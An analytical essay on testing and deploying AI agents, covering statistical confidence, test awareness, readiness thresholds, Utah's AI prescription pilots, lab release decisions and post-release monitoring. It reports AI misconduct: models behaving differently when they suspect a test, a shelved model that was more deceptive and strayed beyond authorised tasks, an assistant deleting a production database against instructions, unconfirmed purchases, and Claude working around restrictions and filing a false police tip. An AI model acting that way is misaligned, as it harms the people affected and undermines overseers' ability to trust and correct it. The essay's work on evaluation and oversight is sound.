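Suppose the task is to open a small online shop. The agent might have to register with a payment company, wait for an identity check, and deal with a supplier whose price list is out of date. A benchmark developer would remove most of these steps because they can't be reset or graded automatically. In an open-world evaluation, these steps are part of what the tester wants to observe. The tester can read the trajectory to see whether the agent failed because it planned badly or because a website blocked automated visitors. A person can also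 help the agent past an irrelevant obstacle, record the help, and see whether the agent can complete the rest.

Open-world evaluations provide very limited statistical evidence. If an agent succeeds in its only run, its true success rate could still be as low as 5% at the 95% confidence level. Three successes in three runs raise that lower limit to only 37%. These evaluations can show that an agent can do something, or reveal an unexpected kind of failure, but a company can't use them to estimate how often to expect either.

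A second team also can't repeat the test exactly. Once the first agent has opened the shop, the accounts already exist and the supplier has already answered. A second agent would deal with different people and perhaps different rules, and the testers might give it more or less help. Other researchers can't measure the success rate again, but if the first team publishes the trajectory and a record of every human intervention, they can check its interpretation and dispute whether the run counts as a success.

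Tests built from recorded work are a compromise between realism and repeatability. The SWE-Together benchmark, described by Baumann and colleagues, turns sessions from SWE-chat into tasks with several rounds of requests and replaces the original developer with a simulated user. Testers can repeat these tasks as often as they like, but the simulated user probably adds random variation and mistakes, as τ-bench's simulated customer did.

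### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic task can give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

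This doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. A model can also consider a possibility without believing it, and it might raise the same possibility during ordinary work. The important questions are whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour and whether suspicion is more common in tests than in use.

Let q be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of harmful actions when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

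q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs, it would act harmfully in about 1.4% of them. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real jobs, it would act harmfully in about 9.6% of those, seven times the rate measured in testing. If suspicion had no effect on how often the model acted harmfully, the two rates would be the same however often it suspected a test.

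Running the same test more times doesn't solve the problem. Out of 1,000 runs, only about 40 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If none of the 1,000 contained a harmful action, a tester who ignored suspicion could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.3%. Based on those 40 runs alone, the upper limit would be about 7%. Even that assumes the tester can identify the 40 runs. A model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

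An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in tests of ability, as long as the agent works equally hard either way. But Microsoft found that directory names that hint at a test, such as "test" and "demo", can change how an agent does ordinary work. A benchmark with such names in its file paths could understate the quality of the code an agent would write for a real product.

A model that recognises a task from its training usually scores higher on it. Keeping the tasks private prevents this, but a model can still detect that a situation looks artificial, which is a separate problem.

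Testers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unusually easy chance to cheat. If the behaviour changes, the original score doesn't carry over directly to real use. If it stays the same, the signs may not affect the model, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing the results with logs of real work helps to separate these explanations, provided the tasks are similar and people check the real work carefully enough to notice failures.

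## Deciding whether an agent is ready for deployment

An agent is ready for a job when the people it affects can tolerate the mistakes it will still make. An agent can meet that standard in one job but not in another, so a company has to decide separately for each use. The company usually has to base that decision on a modest number of test runs, using tasks that only partly resemble the actual work.

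### Criteria for readiness

Besides the success rate, companies weigh an agent's consistency, its cost, the worst harm it could do, whether its actions can be reversed, and whether a person checks its work. That check can matter more than the success rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month and gets 90% of them right. If it issues refunds on its own, 100 customers a month get the wrong refund. If a clerk instead reviews each decision before it takes effect and catches nine in ten mistakes, that number falls to 10.

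Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which several of the researchers behind the twelve reliability metrics sent to NIST, distinguishes augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person approves the agent's work before it takes effect, while in automation the agent's output is the final action. The response argues that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the assistants' code. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system.

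Checking costs money, and a company can estimate when it is worthwhile. Let f be the agent's failure rate, d the share of failures the checker catches, L the average loss from an uncaught failure, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

f × d × L > c

Suppose checking an agent's work costs a company $2 per job and catches 90% of failures, and each uncaught failure costs $50. At a 10% failure rate, checking prevents an average of $4.50 in losses per job. At 1% it prevents only 45 cents, so the company saves money by letting the agent work alone. But if an uncaught failure costs $5,000, checking prevents an average of $45 in losses per job even at a 1% failure rate.

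An assistant also has to save more work than it creates. If an attempt and its review cost $5, and having a clerk redo a rejected job from scratch costs another $8, the average cost per job is $5.80 at a 90% success rate and $9 at 50%. At 50%, the company would spend less by giving every job to the clerk for $8.

An average loss is a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list include Replit's AI assistant deleting a production database against its instructions and OpenAI's Operator buying something without the user's confirmation. A customer can often return a purchase, but a company can recover a deleted database only if it kept a copy.

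An agent's readiness depends on what it is allowed to do as well as how well it does it. A success rate that is too low for an agent that sends payments immediately can be high enough for one whose payments are held for an hour. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted program.

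An agent that performs well on average can still be unsuitable if it is inconsistent. If an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical cases, the airline is not enforcing its own policy and may be liable for the result. Princeton University cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that established that an organisation is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

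### What failure-free tests prove

A team that has run an agent 20 times without a failure knows less about its failure rate than the clean record suggests. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Calculated without the approximation, the bound is 14% after 20 runs, 3% after 100 and about 1% after 300. If the agent then handles 10,000 jobs a month, it could fail up to 1,400 times a month at the 20-run bound and about 100 times at the 300-run bound. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

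Repeating the same tasks makes the results look more precise than they are. If 300 clean runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent either always solves a task or always fails it, the team has only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent results would give.

The bound also doesn't apply to tasks the team used to tune the agent. If the team changes the prompt until all 20 tasks pass, it needs new tasks to estimate the failure rate.

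Other industries require failure rates far lower than most agent tests could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For industrial safety systems, they cite SIL 4, the strictest level of the standard IEC 61508, and give its probability of dangerous failure as below 1 in 100,000. For equipment that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, the standard's actual range is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 each time it is needed. The table shows how much failure-free testing would confirm these standards and some less strict ones.

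| Standard | Highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success | 1 in 10 tasks | 29 runs |
| 99% success | 1 in 100 tasks | about 300 runs |
| 99.9% success | 1 in 1,000 tasks | about 3,000 runs |
| SIL 4, upper end of the range | 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| 99.999% success | 1 in 100,000 tasks | about 300,000 runs |
| Catastrophic errors in aviation | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion flight hours |

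Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years, so no manufacturer could confirm the aviation target by test flights alone. Engineers also rely on software that behaves the same way every time, on analysis of how each part can fail, and on backups that fail independently. Agents provide few of these assurances because their behaviour varies between runs and agents built on the same model often fail together.

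An agent that issues refunds doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, because a wrong refund does far less harm than a plane crash. Safety engineers set stricter targets for failures with worse consequences, and researchers at Princeton University suggest doing the same for agents, with higher thresholds for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. They expect unsupervised high-stakes work to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. A company could confirm 99.9% with 3,000 runs if the tasks were cheap, but confirming 99.999% would take 300,000 runs without a single failure, which would cost $300,000 even at $1 each.

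### How teams decide in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that few teams tried to prove a failure rate before release. The study draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the interviewed teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. The other five had built their own benchmarks.

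Most teams made failures less harmful by restricting the agent. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47%, fewer than five. Shorter runs also make errors less likely. If each step is 98% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 55% for thirty steps and 82% for ten. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox.

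One agent described in the interviews investigates faults in a company's servers and writes reports for engineers, but it cannot change the servers. Other teams let agents write changes in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the real one. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were available to notice them.

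People checked the results in 74% of systems, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The study's abstract says that 74% depended "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many used human evaluation. Only 31 people answered the question, so the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure is roughly 57% to 86%. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In some teams, the judge passed low-confidence answers to experts, who also reviewed a random sample of the rest.

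Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as exact proportions for the whole industry. Models have also improved considerably since 2025, so teams may now allow longer runs. Agents are still hard to evaluate when the results of their work take weeks to appear. For example, a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns how well it did only when the insurer pays or a patient's treatment is delayed.

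Human checks also have measurement errors. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted for real users. Human reviewers scored each interview. Two reviewers who graded the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. Replacing one reviewer with another could therefore change the score more than five months of improvement did. A change in the mix of reviewers had flattened the upward trend in the raw scores.

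A company that relies on human ratings can correct for differences in how strictly reviewers grade by having them grade some of the same work. Otherwise it may hold back a better agent because a stricter reviewer happened to grade it.

### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes topical treatments. Human oversight loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that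 involves a side effect or that the system referred to a clinician.

The company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state to advance. The table shows how likely the pilot is to reveal a serious harm, assuming somebody recognises and reports every case.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of seeing a case in 100 patients | Chance of seeing a case in 500 patients |
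|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A system that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would therefore probably pass both stages. Physicians can also stop the AI's bad prescriptions before anyone uses them, so the absence of harm among the first 100 patients mainly shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together, and is only weak evidence about the AI itself. In addition, the first stage can end after four weeks, before a slower side effect would appear.

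The agreement target better measures the AI's own decisions. Suppose the state counts one decision per patient and requires agreement on at least 95 of the first 100. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass only about 6% of the time, and one at 92% would pass 18% of the time. A system that exactly meets the 95% standard would still fail 38% of the time. The target would therefore usually stop a clearly worse system, but it would also delay some acceptable ones.

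However, agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Two physicians might reasonably choose different creams, and a physician and the AI could both misread the same photograph. Two physicians independently review each of the early cases, so the company could also report how often they agree with each other. A 95% target for the AI would be very demanding if the physicians agree on only 93% of cases, but lenient if they agree on 99%.

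The monthly sample can detect a large change in the disagreement rate but will probably miss a rare error. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100 of them. If ten disagreements trigger an investigation, and the disagreement rate doubles from 5% to 10%, reviewers have about a 55% chance of noticing in the first month. In a normal month, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If the system instead makes one dangerous error per 1,000 prescriptions, the month's sample has a 10% chance of including it. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch errors that cause harm patients notice.

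Nolla Health tested more than 10,000 cases before its first 100 patients, according to its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If those cases were representative and contained no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%. But KSL's report doesn't give the results, and people who pay for an app may photograph and describe their skin differently from the patients in a prepared test.

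These numbers are reasonable mainly because the treatment is low-risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The office also tells companies to treat a handover to a human as the system working correctly, so a company gains nothing from a system that guesses when it should ask. Under the office's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, Nolla Health may not disclaim liability for harm, and the permission is not an endorsement of the product.

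Utah changed its sample size requirement during an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, across 192 drugs. The state later required 250 prescriptions from each group of drugs before that group could advance. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25, and even with no failures among them, a group's true failure rate could have been as high as 11%. With 250 per group and no failures, it could be at most 1.2%.

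In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending that pilot immediately, but the state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This is a good answer to the fear that patients were already in danger, but it doesn't show how safe the system would be without that review. The law firm Hooper Lundy writes that the incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings describe severity, and estimating how often incidents happen would also require the number of renewals.

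### Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Utah can limit its pilot to one product and one condition. A laboratory that releases a general model has much less control over how it is used, because customers will use it with scaffolds, permissions and jobs that the laboratory never tested.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

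Cancelling a planned release is better evidence that a company takes its standards seriously than publishing a policy is. But it doesn't show that the tests would catch a model that misbehaves rarely, or only when it detects no signs of a test. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Developers can also fairly argue that delay has a drawback, since users have to stay with an older model that may make more mistakes.

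METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

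Limited capability is a weak basis for later deployment decisions. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage no longer holds for a more capable model, even if both models behave equally well in every test. Some of the evidence that safeguards work can still apply to the new model. A company that relies on limited capability therefore needs to measure capability again before each release and have stronger evidence about its safeguards ready before its models become capable of serious damage.

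In Anthropic's favour, the outside reviewer, METR, reached the same overall conclusion, and Anthropic let METR see examples it had left out of the public report. Those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the full material.

### Regression tests, staged rollout and rollback

Evidence that an agent is ready applies only to the configuration that was tested. In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever the change might affect. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's reliability changed materially between updates. A newer model can also make an agent worse. One team described in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running alongside new ones because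 upgrades broke its workflows.

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A good regression set consists mostly of tasks the current agent nearly always solves, so new failures stand out. Suppose the current version fails 1% of attempts, and the team blocks any new version that fails at least four of 100 tasks. This rule would block an equally good version only 2% of the time and catch one with a 5% failure rate about 74% of the time, but it would miss most smaller increases in the failure rate.

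A company can use a staged rollout to look for those declines in real work. It sends a small share of jobs to the new version, compares that version's failures with the old version's over the same period, and increases the share if the results are good. Running both versions at once matters because a change in customers' requests affects both.

Small rollout stages limit the damage from a faulty version but take longer to reveal the problem. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% with 80% power takes about 3,800 jobs per version, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. A company with 10,000 jobs a day that sends 1% of them to the new version would need 38 days. During that time the new version would cause about one extra failure a day, compared with 100 a day if it handled every job.

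If the new version is worse, the company can roll back to the old one. Rolling back restores the software but does not undo what the agent has done, such as sending emails or paying refunds. Princeton University considers rollback and undo mechanisms especially important in automation, where no person catches errors before they take effect. A company that uses a hosted model also depends on its provider to keep the old version available.

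### Faults that appear after release

An agent can get worse even if the company using it changes nothing. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic explained how three infrastructure bugs had degraded Claude's responses over the previous weeks. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

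An average score could miss the first bug. If a wrongly routed request were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by only 0.16 points, about a tenth of the usual standard deviation between runs on SWE-bench Verified. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points. An average would also hide that some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

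Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The company promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing only before release would not have been enough, because the servers changed afterwards.

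These difficulties are common. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST's report AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
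| Human factors | How people use the system and whether its output serves them well |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects it has on people |

Anthropic's bugs began as operational faults but appeared to users as a loss of functionality. A company that monitors operations and functionality separately could see the complaints without finding the cause. Rao and colleagues report that records from distributed systems are often fragmented, which makes it harder to connect faults to the problems users see.

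Functionality is the kind closest to a benchmark, but real work often lacks correct labels, which may arrive late, cost too much or never exist. Workshop participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, so a team may see a score fall without knowing whether the drop is large enough to act on. User feedback is a biased substitute, since people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Human reviewers are more dependable but may not keep up as use grows.

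The NIST report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't test solutions. A company can still set its own thresholds before release, for example by deciding how many failures in a week's sample will trigger a rollback. It should also record how many jobs the agent does, because ten incidents in 1,000 jobs would be alarming but ten in a million might be acceptable. Pan and colleagues note that public accounts of AI incidents rarely include such totals.

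Monitoring also has to cover agents before release, because a test with live internet access can affect real people. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government agency sites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

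The false tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, but it prevents a repeat without relying on the model to obey a restriction or on staff to notice when it doesn't.
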